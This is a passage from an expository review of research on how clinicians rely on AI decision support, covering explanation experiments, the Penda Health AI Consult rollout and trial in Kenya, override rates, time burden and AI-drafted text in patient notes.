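This experiment wasn't a fair test of whether explanations protect physicians from bad advice, because each patient's explanations were identical whether the recommendation was safe or unsafe. Reading them closely would not necessarily have exposed the error. The extra attention to unsafe advice is also open to interpretation, because physicians may look longer at any dose that surprises them, including an unusual one that would help the patient. *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care*, another simulation study, notes that sepsis has no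 agreed correct treatment, and it used unsafe doses that most clinicians would consider inappropriate.

Language models often give their advice and explanation in the same block of text, which creates another opportunity for selective reading. Rahdari, Shaikh and colleagues (2026), in *From Retrieving Information to Reasoning with AI*, asked 12 clinicians to think aloud as they worked through complex vignettes. The clinicians readily gave the model details of the case, but then scanned its answer for a single cue that confirmed what they thought and moved on. A clinician who reads this way could easily miss reasons against her diagnosis.

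The clinicians read more critically when the researchers showed the model's reasoning visually or presented the model as a specialist who needed a formal clinical note. The study is too small to estimate how common skimming is, but it suggests that the format of an answer affects how often clinicians skim.

Skipping an explanation is often reasonable. If a radiologist and the software independently identify the same obvious fracture, she gains little by studying a heat map. An evaluator interested in safety should therefore focus on cases where the advice is wrong and the explanation contains a clue to the error. The share of those cases in which clinicians looked at the clue is a more useful measure than average viewing time across all cases.

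### Explanations that fail to expose wrong advice

A randomised trial led by Sarah Jabbour of the University of Michigan, published in *JAMA* in 2023, gave clinicians explanations containing such clues. Hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states read nine vignettes of patients with acute respiratory failure, in which the lungs suddenly stop exchanging gases properly. They assessed whether each patient had pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease. According to The Hospitalist, 226 clinicians saw AI predictions with explanations, and 231 saw predictions alone.

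Patient Safety Learning's *Measuring the impact of AI in the diagnosis of hospitalized patients* (2023) summarises a study in which clinicians saw some predictions from a standard model and others from models that the researchers had deliberately biased. Diagnostic accuracy was 4.4 percentage points above the clinicians' baseline when they saw the standard model's predictions with explanations. It was 11.3 points below baseline with the biased predictions, and explanations did not mitigate this drop.

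The explanations highlighted the information each model had used, which was plainly irrelevant for the biased models. University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* gives the example of low bone density in patients over 80. Bone density does not indicate whether someone has pneumonia, so a clinician who understood the highlighting had good reason to reject the prediction.

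The trial can't show where this check failed. According to Nagendran and colleagues, a user who sees unsafe advice with an explanation is supposed to notice that something is wrong with the explanation and reject the advice. Jabbour's participants may not have looked at the highlighted area. They may have looked without realising that it showed bone, or realised it and assumed that the model had found a pattern unknown to medicine. Eye tracking could identify those who didn't look. To separate the other two groups, researchers would have to ask participants what the highlighting meant before asking whether they believed the prediction.

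An explanation can also make wrong advice more convincing. Teng, Tan and colleagues tested this in *Impact of AI misinformation on diagnostic accuracy and confidence calibration* (2026) with 111 medical students who had not yet begun their main hospital placements. The students answered 25 questions in the style of the US medical licensing examination. One group received no explanations, another correct ones and a third misleading ones. The misleading explanations were plausible, and many went from true premises to a false conclusion.

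Misleading explanations significantly reduced accuracy, while correct ones brought no significant improvement. The students' confidence also didn't reliably distinguish right answers from wrong ones. But the questions seem to have been far too hard for them. The trade publication EndoAI (2026) reports accuracy of 21% without explanations and 23% with correct ones, and guessing would have scored 20% if each question had five options. Correct explanations also helped surprisingly little. Students who knew almost none of the answers should have gained a great deal from reasoning that led to the right one, if they read it, understood it and could see which option it supported. The trial illustrates the risk to beginners working beyond their knowledge, but it is a poor basis for estimating how explanations affect qualified clinicians.

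A larger experiment with students found that explanations had effects in both directions. In Khanna, Wang and colleagues (2025), *When Medical AI Explanations Help and When They Harm*, 257 medical students made 3,855 diagnostic decisions. Explanations raised accuracy by 6.3 percentage points when the AI was right, which was 73% of the time, and lowered it by 4.9 points when the AI was wrong. The average effect was therefore a gain of about 3.3 points:

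$$0.73 \times 6.3 - 0.27 \times 4.9 \approx 3.3$$

If these two effects were the same regardless of the model's accuracy, and all errors were equally serious, explanations would help on balance whenever the AI was right more than about 44% of the time.

Explanations have produced small gains among specialists too. In *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy*, 76 dermatologists averaged 79.9% accuracy with AI predictions alone and 82.7% when explanations were added, although 20 of them did worse with explanations. The review *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful* describes a smaller gain, which was not statistically significant, among 35 neurosurgeons reading brain scans. Their accuracy rose from 82.5% to 87.7% when they saw the AI's prediction, and to 88.5% when they also saw a map of the image areas behind it. These averages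 combine cases where the AI was right with cases where it was wrong, so explanations could have made wrong advice more persuasive in a few cases while helping in many others.

### Were primary care physicians resistant to wrong explanations?

*Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) did make that separation in an experiment with 153 primary care physicians. Each physician looked at 12 photographs of skin conditions and typed in up to three possible diagnoses per photograph. An AI supplied a prediction that was right about 79% of the time. Some physicians saw only the prediction and the model's confidence. Others also saw a heat map, a set of similar images, or a written explanation from GPT-4V, a language model that can process images.

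Wrong predictions had almost no effect on the physicians' accuracy with any of the four displays. In a separate task, 623 members of the public tried to tell melanomas from harmless moles, and wrong AI advice did mislead them. Their accuracy fell by 14.6 percentage points when they saw only the prediction and by 21.1 points when a language model explained it. *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise*, Zewe's MIT News article on the published version, accordingly describes clinicians as resilient to incorrect explanations. In the article, Xu suggests that clinicians already have a diagnosis in mind and check the AI against their training, whereas non-experts use the explanation to form an opinion.

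But the experiment could hardly have detected overreliance in the strict sense, even if it was common, because the physicians made very few correct judgments that wrong advice could have overturned. Without AI, their first-choice diagnosis was right only 11.5% of the time. They made roughly 380 decisions with wrong AI predictions, and at that accuracy they would have got about 44 of these right unaided. Only around half of the physicians recorded a judgment before seeing the AI's prediction, which leaves perhaps 22 correct first judgments, divided among four displays.

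The physicians also seem to have resisted correct advice. With AI, their first-choice accuracy rose to 33%, far below the model's own accuracy. Their accuracy rose from 16% to about 60% when any of their three diagnoses counted, so many had apparently added the AI's suggestion to their list without putting it first. Their apparent ability to catch errors may therefore have been partly a reluctance to adopt the AI's answer, whether it was right or wrong.

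Xu and colleagues used a second measure, which has a similar weakness. They called a participant "deferential" if the only images she got right were ones that the AI also got right. If the AI got two images wrong, a physician with 11.5% accuracy who ignored its advice would still get both wrong 78% of the time. The deferential physicians were less accurate than the others before they saw any advice, but this follows partly from the definition, because less skilled physicians are more likely to misread the images that the AI got wrong anyway.

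Comparisons between the displays are also uncertain. Zewe reports that clinicians performed best with only a prediction. In the preprint, language-model explanations improved accuracy by 8.1 points less than the prediction alone did, but the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.27). The written explanations did seem to bring physicians' confidence closer in line with their accuracy (a correlation of 0.49, compared with 0.08 without AI).

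The 320 medical students who did the same task followed the AI more than the physicians did, whether it was right or wrong. This fits Xu's account of expertise, but physicians might instead just be less willing to follow software. An easier set of images, on which physicians working alone were right about 70% of the time, would properly test their resistance to the AI.

### Patient data that clinicians stop consulting

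AI output can also affect what clinicians read in the chart or see in the image. *Eye-Tracking Evidence That Verifiable Explanations Support Visual Evidence Checking* argues that knowing whether someone adopted an AI recommendation does little to show whether she went back to the original evidence. Researchers can track whether someone reading a chest X-ray returns to the image after seeing the AI's output, or log which notes and results she opens in a patient's chart.

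To measure whether AI draws clinicians away from patient data, researchers need to compare what clinicians view with AI to what similar clinicians view without it. The intensive care experiment couldn't show this effect because it had no group without AI, and the physicians examined each patient before the advice appeared. The same research team's earlier vignette experiment included a condition without AI, on screens with graphs and tables of patient data. Researchers could make the comparison by logging what doctors open on screens like those.

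A fall in viewing time is hard to interpret by itself. A physician who spends 20 seconds on a nurse's note instead of 40 may be reading carelessly, or she may have used an AI summary to find the relevant part. Reading less does harm only if what she skipped would have changed her decision. Researchers can test for this by planting a finding that contradicts the AI's advice and tracking what physicians view.

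Suppose 400 physicians assess the breathless man from the constructed case. Researchers randomly give half of them a low AI risk score and a summary that doesn't mention his calf, while the other half have no AI. Within each half, the triage nurse's note mentions a swollen calf for 100 physicians and not for the other 100. These invented results show how the calculation works:

| | Ordered a scan, swelling in the note | Ordered a scan, no swelling in the note | Effect of the finding |
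|---|---|---|---|
| Without AI | 72 of 100 | 40 of 100 | 32 points |
| With AI | 50 of 100 | 35 of 100 | 15 points |

The drop from 72 to 50 overstates the displacement, because a low score discourages scans even when nothing in the note contradicts it. The last column removes that general effect. The swollen calf led to 32 more scans per 100 physicians without AI, but only 15 more with it.

The access log can then help explain why the note's effect was 17 points smaller with AI. Suppose 80% of physicians opened the note when working without AI and 45% did when working with it. Without AI, an effect of 32 points across all physicians is equivalent to 40 points among those who opened the note. If the note influenced its readers just as much with AI, the effect across all physicians would be 45% of 40, or 18 points. Unread notes would then explain 14 of the 17 lost points. The other 3 might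 come from physicians who read about the calf but gave it less weight because of the low score. This division is approximate, since physicians who still open the note when they have a summary may be more careful than the rest.

The physicians whose version of the note didn't mention the calf saved time by skipping it and lost nothing. But clinicians can't tell whether a note contains something important before opening it, so a hospital has to judge the habit of skipping notes across many patients. If nurses' notes take a minute to read and change the decision for one patient in 50, clinicians spend 50 minutes reading for each decision that improves. That would be well worth it to catch an embolism they would otherwise miss, but perhaps not to choose a slightly better painkiller.

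Clinicians may also re-examine the patient's data after receiving advice. In *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions*, Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues (2026) gave 228 US critical care physicians up to six difficult vignettes, with AI advice on all but one. A panel of five sepsis experts had rated every possible treatment. Physicians who received a single recommended treatment chose an optimal one in 56.3% of decisions, compared with 31.8% if they had always followed the recommendation. When the advice was poor, they often chose a better treatment that was close to the recommended one.

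Sivaraman and colleagues think the recommendation probably prompted physicians to reconsider the case. Seven of the 158 participants who left comments wrote that the AI had made them think harder or re-evaluate the patient, and one said it "made me spend more time thinking about the patient". But the paper reports no observations of what participants read. Physicians working without AI chose an optimal treatment 47.1% of the time, not significantly different from the 56.3%, so much of physicians' success against poor advice may have come from knowledge they already had.

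Physicians could also have made the choices the paper describes by compromising between their own judgement and the advice, without rereading anything. Poor recommendations tended to be further from what physicians chose unaided, so a physician who always moved one step towards the advice would match it when it was good and only come close when it was poor. Recording what physicians opened after the advice appeared would help to distinguish the two explanations.

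Two other groups saw several options to consider or to avoid. Some of their comments described confusion or frustration, and Sivaraman and colleagues suggest that these displays drew attention away from the patient's case. If so, displays meant to leave clinicians more room for their own reasoning may have reduced their time for the patient by giving them more to read about the AI. This evidence also comes from what participants wrote afterwards.

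### Learning from outcomes that contradict the AI

Nurses and physicians in the pilot by Choudhury and colleagues did not become less likely to accept the AI's errors, even with feedback after every vignette. Seeing the consequences of skipping data or accepting a poor explanation might still help clinicians correct the habit, because the later errors in the pilot may have been harder to recognise.

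Feedback at work is less complete than in that pilot, and it can be misleading. A physician who orders a scan because of a high embolism score learns within hours whether the patient had a clot, but if she sends a patient home because of a low score, she may not find out if another hospital later finds one. Suppose 80 of 100 high scores are false alarms and 3 of 100 low scores miss a clot, but only one of those three patients comes back to her. She sees all 80 false alarms but only one missed clot, so she could learn to dismiss high scores and trust low ones too much.

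An experiment could test whether AI advice itself interferes with learning. Two groups of physicians would diagnose the same patients and then learn every patient's outcome, but before diagnosing, only one group would see the AI's advice, some of it wrong in a consistent way. Both groups would then diagnose new patients of the same kind without AI. If only the group that had seen the advice kept making the AI's mistake, despite outcomes that contradicted it, the advice would have had a lasting effect. Missing outcomes could not explain the difference, because both groups would have learned all of them.

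## Trials and usage logs from routine care

Since 2024, clinicians at Penda Health, a private company with 16 clinics in and around Nairobi, Kenya, have used a language model called AI Consult while treating patients. Researchers have compared clinicians who had the tool with colleagues who did not. Most Penda patients see a clinical officer, who has no medical degree but diagnoses and prescribes independently after three years of training and a supervised internship.

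### How AI Consult works

In the first version of the tool, the clinician pressed a button to ask for feedback on her notes. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) describes a second version, introduced in January 2025, that runs automatically. Each time the clinician finishes typing in a main field of the record, such as the diagnosis or the medications, GPT-4o reads everything entered so far and returns a colour. Green means it found no problem. Yellow appears as a bell that she can open or ignore. Red opens a pop-up that she must acknowledge before continuing, though she can keep her plan unchanged. If she changes the plan, the model checks again.

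In Michigan Public's *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians* (2026), a clinical officer recalled a four-month-old boy who seemed to have a cold. A yellow warning flagged his fast heart rate and suggested checking his heart. She listened, heard a murmur and referred him to a specialist, who diagnosed a heart defect.

Unlike most logs from routine care, these records contain the clinician's draft from before the warning, which is close to a first judgment. The draft isn't completely independent, because an earlier warning about the patient's history can influence the diagnosis the clinician enters a few minutes later.

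### What clinicians did with the first version

*Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) studied the version with the button. Between July and September 2024, clinicians used it in 36,670 of 78,366 consultations (47%). A panel of physicians reviewed 1,469 of these and found that 99% of the advice agreed with local guidelines. Clinicians changed nothing in response to the advice in 917 of the reviewed consultations (62%). Some of this may be underreliance, but the panel found no safety concern in the clinician's own notes in 922 of the 1,469, so many notes may not have needed changing.

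The panel considered 115 of the AI's answers potentially harmful. Clinicians appeared to adopt the advice fully in 25 of these cases and partly in 42, or 58% in total. They made changes in response to the AI in only 38% of all visits, which could suggest that bad advice was more persuasive than good advice.

The two percentages measure different things. In 37 cases, the AI's error was omitting an important possible diagnosis. The final note will have the same omission whenever the clinician didn't think of the diagnosis either, even if she ignored the AI. Follow-up reviews found no patient harm from any of the 115 answers.

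### The 2025 rollout

From 30 January to 18 April 2025, Penda gave the second version to a randomly chosen half of the clinicians in each of 15 clinics. Korom and colleagues compared the two halves over 39,849 visits according to their abstract, but the paper's group totals add up to 39,579. A panel of 108 physicians, 29 of them from Kenya, rated the notes from a random sample of 5,666 visits without knowing which clinicians had the tool.

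In the main study period, which began on 1 March, clinicians with AI Consult made 16% fewer diagnostic errors (95% confidence interval 7% to 24%) and 13% fewer treatment errors (7% to 18%). The paper's other figures imply that the share of visits in which the panel found a diagnostic error fell from about 35% to 29%, and the share with a treatment error fell from about 57% to 49%.

OpenAI, which makes GPT-4o, funded the study, selected the physician raters and took part in the analysis. Several authors worked for OpenAI and most of the others for Penda. The raters agreed only modestly about which visits contained errors (a kappa of 0.22 to 0.29, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect). Random disagreement would tend to hide a difference between the groups, so it is unlikely to explain the result.

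A bigger problem is that the raters saw only the notes, and AI Consult prompts clinicians to write more. By the end of the study, the median note was 600 characters long with the tool and 490 without it. A clinician who asked about a symptom but didn't record it could appear to have made an error, so fuller notes could reduce the errors raters counted even if care did not improve. When Penda telephoned patients eight days after their visits, 3.8% of those in the AI group and 4.3% of the others said they were not feeling better. The difference could easily be due to chance, and about 60% of patients did not respond.

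### Red warnings left unresolved

Penda tracked how often a visit ended with a red warning still unresolved, which it called the "left in red" rate. It could calculate this for both groups because the software also ran silently for clinicians without access, recording warnings they never saw. At first, the rate was 35% to 40% in both groups, so showing clinicians the warnings had made little difference.

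Penda then began coaching. Respected colleagues at each clinic explained the tool's strengths and limits, managers discussed cases in which a warning had improved care, and clinicians received their own left-in-red rates and their rank among their peers. The left-in-red rate fell to 20% in the AI group and stayed at 40% in the other group. The reduction in treatment errors was 4% in the first month, statistically indistinguishable from zero, and grew to 13% in the main period.

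Coaching probably helped, but Penda also fixed the software during the first month. Answers had been arriving too slowly to be useful, and red warnings had not always been visible. Some early warnings went unresolved because clinicians hadn't seen them in time, rather than because they had rejected correct advice.

Telling clinicians their rank also gave them a reason to clear warnings even when doing so didn't improve care. A clinician could clear a warning about an incomplete chest examination by examining the child again or just by adding a sentence to the note, and the resulting colour would be the same. Korom and colleagues raise a similar concern about using language models to rate the notes. Treatment errors fell by 21.5% according to GPT-4.1's ratings, but by 12.7% according to the physicians' ratings. The difference may be because clinicians had learned to write notes that a language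 model would rate well.

The share of visits in which the first check produced a red warning also fell in the AI group, from 45% to 35%. Korom and colleagues interpret this as clinicians learning to avoid mistakes before the software pointed them out. Clinicians may also have learned to write notes that were less likely to trigger a warning. A period without the tool, with physicians observing some of the visits, would help distinguish these explanations.

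Staff filed 12 patient safety reports during the rollout, two of them about deaths. One patient was a young adult with chest pain and a fast heart rate, whose clinician did not have access to AI Consult. The software was running in the background and had produced several red warnings, hidden from the clinician, that called for closer examination of the heart and lungs. The other was an infant with vomiting, fever and low oxygen, whose clinician was in the AI group. The software recommended oxygen and another check of the child's breathing, but the death occurred in the first month, and Penda could not establish whether the clinician ever saw the warnings. Korom and colleagues judge that both deaths could potentially have been prevented if the clinicians had seen and followed the advice. They found no report of the advice itself causing harm, but this is weak evidence that it never did, because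 staff file such reports only when they notice a problem.

### The 2026 trial and its two results

A trial of patient outcomes began four days after the rollout ended. In *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 103 clinical officers to work with or without AI Consult and enrolled 9,691 patients. The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, which included return visits for unresolved symptoms, unplanned emergency or hospital care, and safety events such as a missed diagnosis or death. Research assistants telephoned patients on days 3 and 14, and a panel of six Kenyan family physicians decided which events counted as treatment failure.

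Treatment failed for 102 of 4,693 patients in the AI group (2.2%) and 94 of 4,654 in the other group (2.0%). These counts give an odds ratio of about 1.08, which is slightly unfavourable to the AI. After adjustment for clinic and clinical officer, the odds ratio was 0.77 (95% confidence interval 0.55 to 1.08), which favours the AI but is compatible with no effect.

The two results can point in opposite directions because the groups were spread unevenly across the clinics. At the Kawangware clinic, 329 patients were in the AI group and only 24 in the other group, while at Pipeline the numbers were 90 and 585. If treatment failed more often at the clinics that happened to supply most of the AI patients, the overall count would make the AI look worse. An invented example with two clinics shows how:

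| Treatment failures | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Clinic A | 30 of 3,000 (1.0%) | 8 of 1,000 (0.8%) |
| Clinic B | 40 of 1,000 (4.0%) | 96 of 3,000 (3.2%) |
| Both clinics | 70 of 4,000 (1.8%) | 104 of 4,000 (2.6%) |

Within each clinic, patients in the AI group had a fifth fewer failures. In the combined figures, the AI group had more, because most of its patients attended Clinic B, where failures were common in both groups. Comparing patients within clinics removes this distortion. The trial's statistical model made a similar adjustment and also accounted for differences in failure rates between officers that were unrelated to the tool.

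The adjusted figure is therefore the better estimate. It was also the trial's main analysis, so the researchers did not add it in response to an unfavourable count. Estimates for individual clinics favoured the AI at 14 of the 16 clinics, but this adds less support than it seems to, because the model pulls each clinic's estimate towards the overall average.

The trial's best estimate was five fewer treatment failures per 1,000 patients, with a plausible range from 13 fewer to one more. Michigan Public reports this as a 23% decrease that was not statistically significant, but the decrease appears only after adjustment. The researchers designed the trial to detect a halving of treatment failures. Bilal Mateen, one of the researchers, told the broadcaster that a trial would need about 139,000 people to detect a meaningful difference.

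Missing patients also add some uncertainty. The researchers lost contact with a small number of patients (61 in the AI group and 29 in the other), but each group had only about 100 failures, so a few unrecorded failures could change the result.

The family physicians also rated 2,000 sets of notes. With AI Consult, the odds of an appropriate diagnosis, a comprehensive note and an appropriate treatment plan were each about 70% higher. Measures of specific decisions did not show the same improvement. Among patients with a fever who received antibiotics or might have needed them, treatment was correct for 42% with AI and 46% without, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Results for malaria drugs, high blood pressure and child malnutrition were also similar in both groups, although some of these comparisons involved few patients.

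### What clinicians did after 1,000 red warnings

The same physicians reviewed 1,000 red warnings from the trial. They considered the advice definitely or mostly safe and appropriate in 91.8% of cases. Clinicians followed the advice fully in 19.5%, partly in 57.3% and not at all in 23.2%. The physicians judged 71.6% of the clinicians' choices unjustified. That figure alone does not show whether clinicians were rejecting good advice or accepting bad advice, but the flow diagram in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* helps to separate the two:

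| Physicians' rating of the advice | Fully followed | Partly followed | Not followed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Definitely or mostly safe and appropriate | 180 (20%) | 532 (58%) | 206 (22%) | 918 |
| Neutral | 6 (15%) | 25 (63%) | 9 (23%) | 40 |
| Unsafe or inappropriate | 9 (21%) | 16 (38%) | 17 (40%) | 42 |

Clinicians ignored 206 pieces of good advice and fully followed 9 pieces of bad advice. They fully followed good and bad advice at about the same rate, but ignored bad advice more often (40% of the time, compared with 22% for good advice). This suggests some ability to tell good advice from bad, but there were only 42 cases of bad advice.

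The diagram divides the 716 unjustified choices into 15 in which the clinician had followed the advice fully, 487 in which she had followed it partly and 214 in which she had ignored it. It doesn't show how many of these choices involved good advice, but the totals allow a range to be calculated. Clinicians ignored only 26 pieces of neutral or bad advice, so at least 188 of the 214 choices must have involved good advice. The same reasoning gives at least 446 of the 487. In total, clinicians had good advice and didn't fully follow it in between 634 and 693 of the 716 unjustified choices (89% to 97%). They followed bad advice, fully or partly, in at most 25.

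Underreliance was thus much more common than overreliance after these warnings, mainly because good advice was much more common than bad. The measured amount of underreliance depends on whether an evaluator counts advice followed only in part. Assuming the clinician's draft was wrong whenever good advice contradicted it, relative AI reliance was 20% when only advice followed in full counted, and 78% when advice followed in part also counted. A clinician who stopped an unsafe drug but didn't order a recommended test might have prevented most of the harm or very little of it.

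The reviewers may also not have known when clinicians had good reasons to reject advice. In the rollout survey, one clinician complained that the tool showed red warnings when they prescribed injections, even after they had recorded that the patient was vomiting everything. Others wanted the tool to recommend drugs available locally. A reviewer may not know that a clinician rejected a recommended drug because the pharmacy had run out of it.

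A sample of red warnings also leaves out the mistakes that AI Consult failed to flag. In the rollout, the physician raters found diagnostic errors in 20.5% of visits where the tool's last diagnosis check was green, and treatment errors in 33.6% of visits where its last treatment check was green. Some of these may be omission errors, while others would have happened without the software.

### A test with physicians who saw the patients

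In *Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?* (2026), Abaluck, Pless and colleagues had physicians examine patients before judging the AI's effect. At two clinics in Kano, Nigeria, 21 community health workers saw 660 patients. For each patient, they wrote a care plan, received feedback from a language model and revised the plan if they wished. A physician then independently examined and treated the same patient, and later rated the health worker's plans from before and after the feedback. In 491 visits, the order of the plans was properly randomised, so the physician could not tell which was which.

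The health workers changed their prescriptions for 54% of patients and overwhelmingly said the feedback was helpful. Academic physicians who read a sample of the notes preferred the revised plans, but the physicians who had examined the patients saw little or no improvement. With the model's help, health workers ordered fewer malaria tests that would have come back negative, but more negative tests for anaemia and urinary infection. They did not detect significantly more cases of any of the three.

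The model made an average of 3.75 recommendations per patient. Its recommendations on tests and prescriptions were about as likely to move the health worker's plan away from the physician's as towards it. Health workers followed about a third of all recommendations and were only slightly better than chance at choosing the ones that brought their plan closer to the physician's.

This raises doubts about the Kenyan figure of 91.8%, which also came from reviewers who had not seen the patients. If some of the advice that seemed good to them was wrong for the patient, some of the apparent underreliance in Kenya was sound judgment. But the Nigerian result may not apply directly to Kenya. The Nigerian health workers had less training for the cases they saw, and said they would normally refer 77% of the patients to a physician. The physicians' plans could also be wrong, and patients may have given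 the second clinician information they had not given the first.

### Override rates and sepsis warnings

Hospitals have long counted how often clinicians dismiss, or override, computer alerts. The count is easy to obtain, but it is a poor measure of reliance unless someone also checks which alerts were correct. About 88% of the alerts from the sepsis warning system mentioned earlier were false, or 880 of every 1,000. Physicians who dismissed exactly those 880 would have an override rate of 88%. Physicians who dismissed 820 false alerts and 60 of the 120 true ones would have the same rate, even though they would have rejected half of the correct warnings.

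It is also tempting to compare patients whose alerts clinicians answered promptly with patients whose alerts they didn't. Suppose 1,000 patients with sepsis trigger an alert. Half have a high fever and no other serious illness, and 10% of them will die. The other half have several illnesses that obscure the diagnosis, and 30% of them will die. In this invented example, answering the alert makes no difference to anyone's survival:

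| | Deaths, alert answered promptly | Deaths, alert not answered promptly |
|---|---|---|
| Straightforward patients | 40 of 400 (10%) | 10 of 100 (10%) |
| Complicated patients | 30 of 100 (30%) | 120 of 400 (30%) |
| All patients | 70 of 500 (14%) | 130 of 500 (26%) |

Physicians answer more promptly when the alert matches what they already suspect, so most prompt answers are for patients who are more likely to survive. The overall death rates then make a useless alert appear to prevent almost half of the deaths. The bias can also make a helpful alert look harmful if nurses and physicians rush to the sickest patients first.

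Researchers can adjust for age, blood pressure and other recorded differences, but the record may not show why a physician hesitated. Timing is also a problem, because when a patient dies 20 minutes after an alert, clinicians have had little chance to answer it within the hour, so the patient tends to fall into the unanswered group.

The same problem affects the Kenyan warnings. In the rollout, physicians found diagnostic errors in 46% of visits that ended with the diagnosis still marked red, compared with 20.5% of those where it ended green. This is good evidence that the colours correspond to quality as physicians judge it. It doesn't show that resolving a red warning would have prevented the error, because the unresolved cases may have been harder, or their clinicians generally less careful.

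A fairer comparison uses silent warnings like Penda's and includes every patient who triggered a warning, whether or not anyone saw or answered it. Among visits with a red warning about the diagnosis, clinicians with AI Consult made 31.5% fewer diagnostic errors than clinicians whose warnings were hidden. This comparison becomes less fair over time. Clinicians in the AI group learned to avoid red warnings, so the visits that still triggered one may have become harder than those in the other group. Randomly hiding a few warnings from each clinician would help, though a hospital would need a safe way to handle urgent ones.

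### Why the two Kenyan studies disagree about time

In the rollout, the median time a clinician spent attending to a patient was 16.4 minutes with AI Consult and 13.0 minutes without it. In the trial that followed, the median consultation took 11 minutes in both groups.

Part of the disagreement comes from using medians. The middle half of consultations in the trial lasted 8 to 17 minutes with AI and 7 to 17 without it, and a test comparing the whole range of times found a small difference (p = 0.031). The trial paper describes visits with AI as slightly longer. But the estimated difference was at most about a minute, much less than the 3.4 minutes in the rollout.

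Visit times for clinicians without AI also differed between the two studies (13 minutes and 11), so the researchers may have timed visits differently or included different kinds of patients. Changes in how clinicians worked could also explain some of the gap. During the rollout, Penda coached clinicians who had the tool to complete the record while the patient was present, because some had been writing it up after sending the patient for medicine. If the record system timed visits by activity in the record, earlier typing could lengthen the measured visit without adding work.

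The rollout also included the month when the software was slow, and clinicians may have needed less time after they learned to avoid common warnings. Neither timing comparison adjusted for the uneven spread of patients across clinics, which could have made AI visits look longer or shorter than they were.

Korom and colleagues attribute the extra time to clinicians acting on the advice. They found similar visit lengths in the two groups when the software had run only a few checks, and a gap that grew with the number of checks. But the software runs another check each time a clinician revises an entry, so a long visit with many revisions will also have many checks. The pattern fits their explanation but doesn't show how much time a warning adds.

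### Reading, checking, interruption and after-hours work

A hospital that wants to reduce the time burden needs to know where the minutes go. Modi (2026), in *When AI Becomes Extra Work*, an opinion article about hospital systems, distinguishes several tasks that a single alert can create. A clinician may have to look up the data behind a risk score, acknowledge the alert and record why she disagrees with it, even when her decision was already clear. In the constructed embolism case, the time could be divided like this:

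| Type of time | What the physician does | How to measure it |
|---|---|---|
| Reading | Reads the score and the model's four paragraphs | Time from the advice appearing to her next action |
| Checking | Searches the chart for the missing operation | Chart views after the advice, compared with similar cases without AI |
| Interruption | Closes a pop-up and works out where she was in the order | Time until she resumes the order, and mistakes in completing it |
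| After-hours work | Finishes the note at home and explains why she overrode the score | Activity in the record after her shift |

Visit length combines the first three and excludes the fourth. A tool can therefore appear to save time by moving work to the evening. It can also appear to take more time by moving evening work into the visit, as may have happened at Penda.

Software can delay clinicians even when it gives no advice. In early tests of AI Consult, clinicians paused after each entry in case a warning was coming, so Penda added a green tick to show they could continue. Testers also got stuck in a loop, because acknowledging a red warning triggered another check of the unfinished note, which often produced another warning.

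The timing of advice also matters. Penda first considered running the checks as the patient left for the laboratory or pharmacy. By then the clinician had usually explained the plan, and changing it meant an awkward second conversation. Checking earlier avoids that conversation but interrupts the clinician more often. The trial by Everett and colleagues suggested that requiring clinicians to record their own answer before they see the advice adds more time.

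Time spent may not capture the whole burden on clinicians. Modi cites research in which clinicians who received more alerts reported heavier workloads and more exhaustion, even when the alerts had become more accurate. Modi also cites research that found AI tools reduced the time spent on each note while clinicians reported more mental fatigue. These findings are associations and self-reports, but they are a reason to measure fatigue separately from time.

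### An arithmetic example: minutes per patient and patients per day

Suppose a clinical officer has 440 minutes for patients in a shift and each visit takes 11 minutes. She can see 40 patients, or between five and six an hour, which is the pace that the clinical officer described to Michigan Public. If the AI makes each visit longer, she must either see fewer patients or work longer:

| Average extra time per patient | Patients seen in 440 minutes | Extra work if she still sees all 40 |
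|---|---|---|
| None | 40 | None |
| 30 seconds | 38 | 20 minutes |
| 1 minute | 36 | 40 minutes |
| 3.4 minutes, the difference in the rollout | 30 | 2 hours 16 minutes |

This calculation requires the average extra time, because the median can be misleading. If one visit in five produces a warning that takes five minutes to resolve, the median visit may hardly change, but the average rises by a minute and the clinic loses four appointments a day.

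The rollout figures imply one fewer visit with a treatment error for every 14 visits with AI Consult. Preventing one such visit would take about 47 minutes of clinician time at 3.4 extra minutes per visit, or about 14 minutes at one extra minute. Whether the extra time is worthwhile depends on how serious the errors are and what happens to the patients clinicians no longer have time to see. A trial that follows only patients who reach a clinician would not detect harm to patients who don't.

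## Audits of AI text in patient records

In the Kenyan trial, reviewing physicians gave higher ratings to notes written with AI Consult, but some of the better reasoning may have come from the software. To find out, an evaluator has to trace the text to its source and check whether the clinician had her own reasons for including it.

### What an assessment is for

A note usually ends with an assessment and plan, in which the clinician explains what she thinks is wrong, why, and what she will do about it. According to the conference abstract *How Original?*, hospital progress notes were originally meant to give a concise, current account of the patient's condition and the clinician's thinking. Colleagues rely on the note to continue the patient's care. The *Lancet* essay *Clinician as editor* (2024) points out that it also gives the clinician legal protection and supports payment.

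In the United States, billing guidelines from the 1990s gave physicians credit for the number of body systems they asked about and examined. The 2021 and 2023 revisions shifted the emphasis to the physician's reasoning in the assessment, as Scott MacDonald, a physician at UC Davis Health, explains in AHRQ's *"Copy and Paste" Notes and Autopopulated Text in the Electronic Health Records*. Software that drafts an assessment therefore saves work on the part of the note that matters most for payment.

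*Clinicians' rationale for editing ambient AI–drafted clinical notes* (Guo, Hu and colleagues, 2026) reports interviews with 30 clinicians at the University of California, Irvine, about an ambient scribe, a tool that listens to the visit and drafts the note. Many edited the drafts both to correct them and to meet billing and legal requirements. A neurosurgeon, for example, had to specify that a patient had tried physical therapy for a certain number of weeks, or the insurer would not approve an operation.

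### How AI reasoning gets into a note

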